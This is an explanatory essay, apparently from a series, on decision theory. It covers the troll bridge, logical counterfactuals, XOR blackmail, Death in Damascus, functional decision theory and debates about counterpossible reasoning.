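The chicken rule plays a part in every version of the problem, but dropping it would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski thinks are much more common than trolls. Measuring the length of proofs has not helped either. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue Garrabrant's conjecture with a related measure, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

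An agent that uses an intervention like Pearl's sets its own action to "cross" and leaves the consistency of arithmetic as it was. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that arithmetic is inconsistent, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it crosses. Eisenstat originally presented the troll bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that includes any method that separates what an action would cause from what it would indicate. Demski was sceptical for a long time because he did not see how anyone could say which mathematical facts depend causally on which others.

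In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski explains that Eisenstat did not think this question needed an answer. Probability theory requires a person's probabilities to fit together, for example that the chances of rain and no rain tomorrow add up to 1, but it does not determine how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise let agents hold almost any beliefs about the results of their actions, subject to a few rules. The main rule is that if an agent believes an action would have a certain result, and it takes the action, the result must follow, so an agent can test these beliefs by acting on them.

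Such an agent can cross the bridge. Even if it proved D, it could believe that it would get 10 by crossing, because the rules do not force its beliefs about actions to agree with the material conditional. Crossing despite a proof of D therefore no longer implies that the agent has a bad reason for crossing, so the argument fails before the step that uses Löb's theorem.

Demski nevertheless rejects this permissive theory. He argues that if an agent's expected payoff from supposing an action differs from its expected payoff conditional on that action, someone can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent will accept but that together are certain to lose it money. Eisenstat eventually accepted the argument.

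An agent that follows the permissive theory also seems to learn badly from Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the open box contains $1, and the closed box contains $10 or nothing. The agent believes that taking both boxes always adds a dollar. When it takes one box and gets $10, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. When it takes both and gets $1, it concludes that the closed box alone would have given it nothing. It never sees the result of the choice it did not make, so it may keep its belief forever.

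Demski wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in every situation the agent actually faces, without one being calculated from the other. Suppose both expectations are 10 for crossing the bridge and 0 for staying off. If we then assume that D is provable, as in the first step of the proof, the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the other expectation can stay at 10. The agent might then have crossed because crossing looked worthwhile, and the troll does not punish crossing for that reason. The proof therefore fails to establish D, and the conditional expectation never actually falls. The two expectations differ only under a false assumption, so nobody can exploit the difference by offering bets.

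A determined troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differed. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and that agents that do decide by them don't cross anyway. Nobody could cross successfully, so not crossing would no longer be a mistake.

The missing piece is a set of rules that makes the two expectations agree in practice but lets them differ where the proof needs them to agree. Demski says he has not constructed one.

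### Conditional probability without the ratio

One way to build such a theory might be to redefine conditional probability. The probability of arriving safely given that the agent crosses is usually defined as P(cross and arrive safely) / P(cross). Once the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, the numerator is zero, so the conditional probability is zero too.

Demski suggests taking conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by this ratio. He thinks of it as the price of a single contract that pays out if the agent crosses safely and is refunded if the agent doesn't cross. A trader who has read the proof of D can bet against a safe arrival, but makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If that never happens, the price can stay high. The refund also helps with Newcomb's problem, because an agent no longer has to settle bets about the choice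 it didn't make.

Philosophers have often questioned the ratio as a definition, since it is undefined when the condition has probability zero. According to Demski, they still accept it wherever it is defined. He would have to reject it even in those cases, because the agent on the bridge gives crossing a positive probability. His version would probably still need the chicken rule. He, Eisenstat and Garrabrant could not quickly work out how to fit such contracts into a logical inductor.

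### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, another researcher on these problems, doubts that an agent should ever have to imagine its own program producing a different output, because that situation is contradictory. She describes two ways to avoid having to do so.

Under counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, and it can use material conditionals to compare its options. Once it knows, the conditionals about the other options become vacuously true and it no longer needs them. Taylor acknowledges as a drawback that two agents with different information may disagree about whether a choice was good, with no common standard to settle it. She also accepts that this approach probably needs the chicken rule, and so has trouble with the troll bridge.

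Demski objects that nonrealism doesn't have to rely on material conditionals, and that the troll bridge is a good reason to avoid them. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he separates two ideas that he thinks Taylor combines. He agrees that beliefs about untaken actions are subjective, but he thinks it is probably wrong to treat supposing an action like learning that it happened.

Taylor came to prefer her other proposal, policy-dependent source code. A policy specifies what an agent does in response to everything it might observe. If an agent with program A had acted differently, it would have had a different policy and therefore a different program, B, and it would have found B when it inspected its code. The imagined situation then contains no contradiction, but its past differs from the real one because somebody must have written B. Taylor thinks this also makes the chicken rule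 unnecessary. A proof that program A takes the five implies nothing about an agent that takes the ten, because that agent would not be running A.

Demski worries that the agent would have to imagine worlds too unlike its own. Suppose it has chosen between two paths many times, and the left path has always yielded a reward of 10 and the right path 5. To consider going right, it must imagine a world in which someone built it to go right despite this experience. In such a world the usual rewards might be rare, and the right path might be likely to yield 100. The agent would then go right because of a reward unrelated to the actual path.

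Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger, because if a program is designed to pick the best path and the left path is obviously best, it is easier to imagine the agent having some other program than to imagine this program picking the path on the right. Demski found the proposal more plausible after their exchange, but still expected it to fail in cases like this one. The proposal doesn't clearly solve the troll bridge either. Taylor notes that the result depends on how the agent imagines its program differing. If it imagines its usual program with a special instruction to cross, a troll could count that instruction as a dumb reason.

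### When an agent can trust itself

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study a related question about self-knowledge: when would an agent leave its own later decisions alone instead of reprogramming itself? Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that need proof that their later decisions will be good. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this to sketch proofs that some agents using probabilities would have no reason to modify themselves.

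Armstrong's observation does not help the probabilistic agent on the bridge, because the agent's probabilities must agree with whatever is provable. The argument applies Löb's theorem to the proofs, not to the probabilities.

The results in *Understanding Trust* also require a fair world, in which an agent's payoff depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. The simplest version of the troll bridge is fair, because the troll checks only whether the agent crosses and whether arithmetic is consistent. Someone could dismiss the more damaging version as unfair, since its troll asks whether the agent crossed because of the chicken rule, which depends on how the agent thinks. But the agent's certainty that it would be blown up would be just as odd.

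Demski and colleagues offer conjectures instead of theorems for agents that can't work out everything their beliefs imply. They want such an agent to keep the commitments it would have made in advance, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them could be arbitrary.

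## The termite letter: choices that make a described situation impossible

The agent at the troll bridge rejected a good action because taking it would have been a bad sign. People can also make the opposite mistake, paying for something useless because paying would be a good sign. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) illustrates this with a puzzle called XOR blackmail, where "XOR" is the logician's word for "exactly one of the two".

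A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor has found out whether the rumour is true, and he can predict perfectly how she would respond to a letter. He writes to her and asks for $1,000 if exactly one of the following is true, and otherwise he sends nothing:

- She has no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter.
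- She has termites, and she would not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule, and she knows that he follows it. If the letter arrives, should she pay?

### Which situations are possible

There are four combinations of letter and termites. Two of them are possible if she would pay, and the other two are possible if she would refuse:

| | If she would pay | If she would refuse |
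|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | impossible | loses $1,000,000 |
| Letter, no termites | loses $1,000 | impossible |
| No letter, termites | loses $1,000,000 | impossible |
| No letter, no termites | impossible | loses nothing |

People who receive the letter have termites if and only if they refuse to pay. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends that she pay, since paying would be evidence that she has no termites. Causal decision theory recommends that she refuse, because paying does not affect whether she has termites.

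Suppose 1 per cent of houses have termites. A homeowner who would pay loses $1,000,000 in 1 per cent of cases and $1,000 in the other 99 per cent, so she loses $10,000 + $990 = $10,990 on average. A homeowner who would refuse loses $1,000,000 in 1 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise, which averages $10,000. Both have termites equally often, and being willing to pay affects only in which cases the letter comes.

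The predictor does not have to be perfect. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, every combination is possible, but a recipient who refuses has an even chance of having termites, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for one who pays. Evidential decision theory still recommends paying, and paying is still the more expensive policy. Nate Soares, in a 2017 conversation that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, suggests that even 51 per cent accuracy could be enough for the theory to recommend paying if termites were expensive enough. With the figures above, 51 per cent would fall slightly short, because paying would reduce the expected loss from termites by about $790, which is less than the $1,000 payment. It would be enough if termites cost $2,000,000.

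### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares was answering an anonymous commenter who suspected that problems involving perfect predictors are self-contradictory. The commenter argued that if the homeowner has the letter and pays, she must be in a world without termites, "as otherwise there is a contradiction", so she seems able to change whether she has termites now. The commenter concluded that the best policy beforehand is never to pay, but the best choice after receiving the letter is to pay.

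Soares denied the second half, because paying has no effect on the termites. He agreed that the homeowner can bring about a contradiction, but he thinks all choice works this way. A program that makes decisions works out what would follow from each available action and outputs the best one. Its programmer wrote it so that "this program chooses a worse action" contradicts its code. Similarly, someone who writes tax software ensures that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer is the one that completes the tax return.

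Because the homeowner would refuse to pay, the combination of a letter and no termites is inconsistent. She never observes this combination, but the predictor has to consider it. He imagines sending the letter to her termite-free house, sees that she would refuse, and concludes that his rule forbids him to send it. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". His co-author Benjamin Levinstein compared this to backward induction, where players consider moves they could reach only if somebody had been irrational.

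When the homeowner holds the letter, refusing contradicts only her hope that the house is sound. She doesn't know that it is, so she can't rule out refusing by contradiction.

Soares's claim is narrow, because the homeowner's policy determines only which two rows of the table can occur. Refusing doesn't remove termites from any house, and nobody can make a contradiction true.

Soares gives another example that doesn't involve a predictor. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. The problem also stipulates that she knows she takes the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray hits her.

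An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she took the $100, a ray must have hit her and she would lose $900 overall. She takes the $1, which makes the stipulation true. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice doesn't affect cosmic rays, so the $100 is $99 better whether or not one has hit her. She takes the $100 without being hit, and the stipulation turns out to be false.

The first agent is much like the agent in the five-and-ten problem, whose low estimate of the ten was correct only because it took the five. Soares concludes that a good decision procedure should make some descriptions of bad situations inconsistent. If an action contradicts a supposed fact about the agent, we may have to reject the supposed fact, but only if it depends on the agent's choice. If the problem had stipulated that the $100 was counterfeit, the agent could not have made it genuine by taking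 it.

### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory recommends refusing to pay for the letter and taking the $100, but it does worse in Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death visits you in Damascus and tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted which city you would be in, and he must now go there. He predicts perfectly. You value your life at $1,000, and you can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo:

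| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | 0 | 1,000 |
| You flee | 999 | −1 |

Only the top left and bottom right cells are possible. Since you die in both, you might as well stay and save the dollar.

A causal decision theorist also considers the other two cells, because her choice does not causally affect where Death goes. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that she will stay, and therefore that Death will be in Damascus. Staying then seems worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as she leans towards fleeing, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better.

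Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce proposed that she should keep adjusting her beliefs until neither option looks better. She ends up 50.05 per cent sure that she will stay, and each option then seems worth $499.50, although she knows that she will die whichever she chooses. Soares and Levinstein assume that she now decides by a mental coin toss with the same odds, which Death can also predict. She dies every time, and nearly half the time she also pays for the journey. Arntzenius thinks the theory then tells her only what to believe, not what to do. The later journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* objects that a decision theory ought to guide action.

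The anonymous commenter instead blamed the problem. If Death is certain to find a causal decision theorist, either she has false beliefs about what she will do or she doesn't choose the best response to her beliefs. Game theorists normally assume that players avoid both mistakes. Soares replied that this conclusion depends on what "best response" means. If you suppose that Death's prediction would match whatever you chose, your best response is to stay, and you can know that you will stay. His reply assumes a method of evaluating hypothetical choices that causal decision theorists reject, but the commenter's objection likewise assumes the method they accept.

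In Arif Ahmed's version, you lose more by following the theory's advice. Fleeing is free, and for $1 you can buy a random coin that will choose a city for you. Death can't predict how the coin lands, so buying it gives you an even chance of survival, worth $500, or $499 after the coin's price. If you don't buy it, you are certain to die. But a causal decision theorist will always value at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, so she doesn't buy the coin.

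Soares and Levinstein allow that another version of causal decision theory might recommend the coin, so they add a case meant to count against every standard version. You can now also climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you talk to the gods, which makes the trip worth $500 to you overall. If you climb and survive, you are $1 worse off because the climb is expensive. The other payoffs are the same as before, except that going to Aleppo is free.

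| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Staying is better in every column, so a causal decision theorist will not climb. She dies in one of the cities and gets nothing, while anyone who climbs gets $500.

### Functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein's alternative is functional decision theory. According to Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals and returns an action. She should then ask which output of that function would have the best results. If we call the function F, the value of an act *a* is:

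V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(F = *a*)) *u*(*o*)

This is the causal formula from the firing squad section, except that the agent intervenes on the function instead of the act, much as we had to intervene on the riflemen's agreement instead of one man's shot.

The change matters when something else computes the same function as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the other will almost certainly show the same, though neither affects the other. They say two physical systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it.

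Death has worked out what you would do by running something very like your decision procedure. If you suppose that the procedure outputs "flee", you must also suppose that Death goes to Aleppo. Fleeing is then worth −1 and staying is worth 0, so you stay. In the termite problem, the predictor's letter depends on the homeowner's decision procedure but the termites do not, so she refuses to pay. In the smoking lesion problem she smokes, because a lesion doesn't compute anything. In Newcomb's problem she takes only the closed box, because the predictor has a model of her.

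### Supposing that a calculation comes out differently

If the homeowner's function returns "refuse" for a given input, it cannot return "pay" for that input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 7337. Yet to compare her options, she has to suppose that it returns "pay". A conditional whose "if" part is impossible is called a counterpossible. She could avoid the impossibility by supposing that she had a different function, as in Taylor's proposal of policy-dependent source code. But Yudkowsky and Soares want her to ask what would happen if this same function had a different output. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, though they think it's clear what follows from them in the cases they discuss.

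Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles can be false. David Lewis's theory makes them all true. On his account, a counterfactual is false only if, in some possible situation, its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, and an impossible "if" part isn't true in any possible situation. Timothy Williamson (not the Timothy Luke Williamson who wrote about determinism with Sandgren) defends this view. He grants that many counterpossibles sound false, but attributes this to our rule of thumb that "if A, then B" rules out "if A, then not B", which is reasonable only when A is possible.

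Daniel Nolan rejected this view in 1997. One of his examples is that if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. It seems false that they would have cared. To allow for this, Nolan added impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones.

Both sides can appeal to reductio arguments. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers the proof that there is no largest prime. If there were one, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1, and the result would be a prime larger than any of them. Mathematicians accept each of these counterpossibles, including the last, which contradicts the supposition. They seem willing to say "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows mathematically from A. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If supposing works this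 way, then if the agent's function returned "take both boxes" in Newcomb's problem, the closed box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz concludes that functional decision theory would then be doomed.

Someone who agrees with Nolan can reply that mathematicians don't accept every such conditional. A student who wrote "if there were a largest prime, 6 would be prime" and stopped there would get no marks, even though the sentence is true on Lewis's view. Lewis's defenders can answer that she would lose marks for leaving out the derivation, not for writing something false.

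Reductio arguments don't seem to settle this, because a mathematician supposes something in order to reach a contradiction and then discards the supposition, while the homeowner has to keep using hers to choose an action. If every counterpossible is true and her supposition is impossible, she can "prove" that paying would have any result at all.

### Does the agent have to suppose the impossible?

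Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that people following functional decision theory seldom need counterpossibles. The supposition "if the first train of the day left at nine" could be about the particular train that is actually first, or about whichever train would be first. Similarly, the homeowner can suppose that "my decision function" returns "pay", using the phrase to mean whichever function she would have. This is possible because she could have had a different function. Schwarz likewise asks why she shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays.

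Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks this reading is enough to give the theory's intended answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. It also suits people better, since they rarely know which function describes their decisions.

An agent needs the impossible supposition only if it is certain which function it has and would remain certain while supposing a different output. An artificial agent that can read its own code might be in this position. But Kocurek notes that even this conflicts with a condition Nolan discussed, that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Under that condition, an agent that supposes "my function returns 'pay'" should consider possible worlds where it has a different function before impossible worlds where it has the same one.

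Schwarz also doubts that an agent could have coherent probabilities after supposing something impossible. The agent would presumably stay certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that its function returns "refuse", yet it would also be certain that the function returns "pay".

Kocurek answers by distinguishing the agent's words from the theorist's. Suppose an agent imagines that it is both raining and not raining. The agent gives "it is raining" and "it is not raining" a probability of 1 each, for a total of 2. But the agent must be using "not" in an unusual sense that allows both sentences to be true. A theorist who keeps the ordinary sense of "not" can still describe the agent's beliefs with probabilities that add up to 1.

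This also suggests that we can evaluate a counterpossible by finding another interpretation of the words that makes the "if" part true, then checking whether it also makes the "then" part true. Kocurek admits that very many interpretations are possible and that context must determine which are reasonable. He suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which ways of supposing work best. His method shows that impossible suppositions can be coherent, but the homeowner would still need to know what else changes when her function's output changes.

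### What else would be different?

In a problem that Andy Egan published in 2007, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would prefer a world without psychopaths, but not if you had to die, and you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Soares and Levinstein describe several ways to apply functional decision theory to this problem. They prefer to assume that whether you are a psychopath depends on how you would choose, and therefore on your function. On that model, if you pressed the button, you would be a psychopath and would die. But if psychopathy is a condition that influences your choices, like the lesion, it does not depend on your function. The theory does not determine which model is right.

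Schwarz raises the same difficulty about other decisions. Suppose the function actually returns B in one problem and C in another. If an agent supposes that it returns A in the first, can she assume that it still returns C in the second? If not, she might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man might never have been born. It therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and would be better off without them.

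In *Functional Decision Theory*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that these questions have no answers. A predictor is unlikely to run an exact copy of the agent's function. If it doesn't, the theory's advice depends on whether one mathematical function would have a different output if another had an output that it can't have. Without a fact about this, the theory gives no advice in such cases, even in Newcomb's problem.

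Correlations can't supply the missing fact. Suppose a gene inclines people to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at people's genes. Learning that your function returns "take one box" would be evidence that you lack the gene, and therefore that the closed box is full. But if you acted on that evidence, you would be using a version of evidential decision theory, and it would have the same problem with the smoking lesion case.

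It may not even be clear whether two systems compute the same function. Bentham's Bulldog quotes an example by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which a foreign calculator works like ours except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if people in that country use it for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines whether the functions are the same.

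### After the letter has arrived

Causal and functional decision theorists agree that the homeowner should refuse, so the termite letter can't show which theory is better. They disagree about ordinary blackmail. In Schwarz's example, you can pay $1 to stop a blackmailer from ruining you, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict your choices are less likely to target you if you would refuse. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because "you are being blackmailed" and no longer have the option of avoiding it.

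A reader answered that this situation is impossible if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, since nobody would blackmail someone certain to refuse. Schwarz explained that he meant a highly reliable predictor, not a perfect one. This weakens Soares's defence, because refusing then makes the bad situation unlikely but not impossible.

MacAskill's Bomb example, which Bentham's Bulldog repeats, is an especially unpleasant case of this. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. According to functional decision theory,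 you should take the box with the bomb, because agents who would do so almost always get an empty box for free.

Soares suggests that an agent in such a problem should act as though she doesn't yet know whether her situation is consistent, since she may be in a situation that the predictor is only imagining. Bentham's Bulldog replies that she knows she is not a simulation, because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that if she were one, she would have no selfish reason to help the real person. One answer to the first reply is that the simulation would no longer predict her accurately if her decision took account of a difference between them. The second reply is harder to answer if the agent is purely selfish.

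The critics can accept that being someone who refuses blackmail is useful. Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes useful dispositions from rational acts and argues that decision theory is about acts. Schwarz adds that we could give an agent the useful disposition without changing its decision theory. A causal decision theorist who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

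A causal decision theorist could also commit in advance to refusing. Soares objects that she will see no reason to commit once the other side has made its observations. In one example, a researcher has copied an AI system's source code and can release a virus that would cost the system $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he concludes from the copy that the system will pay. The system can still rewrite itself before he decides, but this will not change the copy he already has. A system that follows causal decision theory therefore pays, and he can predict this. One that follows functional decision theory refuses, so he has no reason to release the virus.

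### A pragmatic version

Bentham's Bulldog's criticism has drawn several replies. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends functional decision theory's recommendations but leaves the question of impossible suppositions to others. Another defender proposes a "pragmatic" version that tries to do without them:

1. Find the act that causal decision theory recommends, and treat it as the default.
2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that seem to match your own decision process, once you have relabelled their inputs and outputs if necessary.
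3. For each match, work out which choice would be best if the other process changed along with yours, allowing for the probability that the match isn't real.
4. Depart from the default only if another choice has a higher expected payoff.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, with a million dollars at stake, you expect the closed box to be empty unless the predictor is simulating you. You should then take only that box if you think the chance of being simulated is above 0.1 per cent, since 0.1 per cent of a million dollars is the $1,000 you would give up. In the termite problem, the homeowner refuses to pay by default. The predictor's model of her matches her decision process, but paying because of that match would raise her average loss from $10,000 to $10,990, so she still refuses.

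MacAskill's calculators are no longer a difficulty, because adding or removing the minus sign turns one calculator's outputs into the other's. The agent also doesn't need to settle what they "really" compute. In the gene version of Newcomb's problem, she takes both boxes, because changing her decision would not change her gene. If she isn't sure how a predictor works, she can test him, for example in randomised trials that separate people's decisions from their genes.

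This replaces a question about impossible worlds with one that an agent can investigate. She must still decide what to vary, since step 3 has her suppose that another process changes along with her own. The defender concedes that the method would fail against a predictor who rewarded whichever choice the method ranked second. The method also still implies that an agent must treat two equally accurate predictors differently if one uses simulation and the other uses genetic testing, which Bentham's Bulldog finds implausible.

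The defender compares the predictor in Bomb to a criminal who encrypts companies' data for ransom. Attacking a company that refuses to pay costs him money, so he attacks only those he expects to pay. He will almost never attack a company that always refuses, but if he does so by mistake, the company will lose its data. The defender accepts that a good policy can lead to such a loss, as in many games, while critics look only at the choice the company faces after the attack. The defender doesn't think the meaning of "rational" can settle which of them is right.
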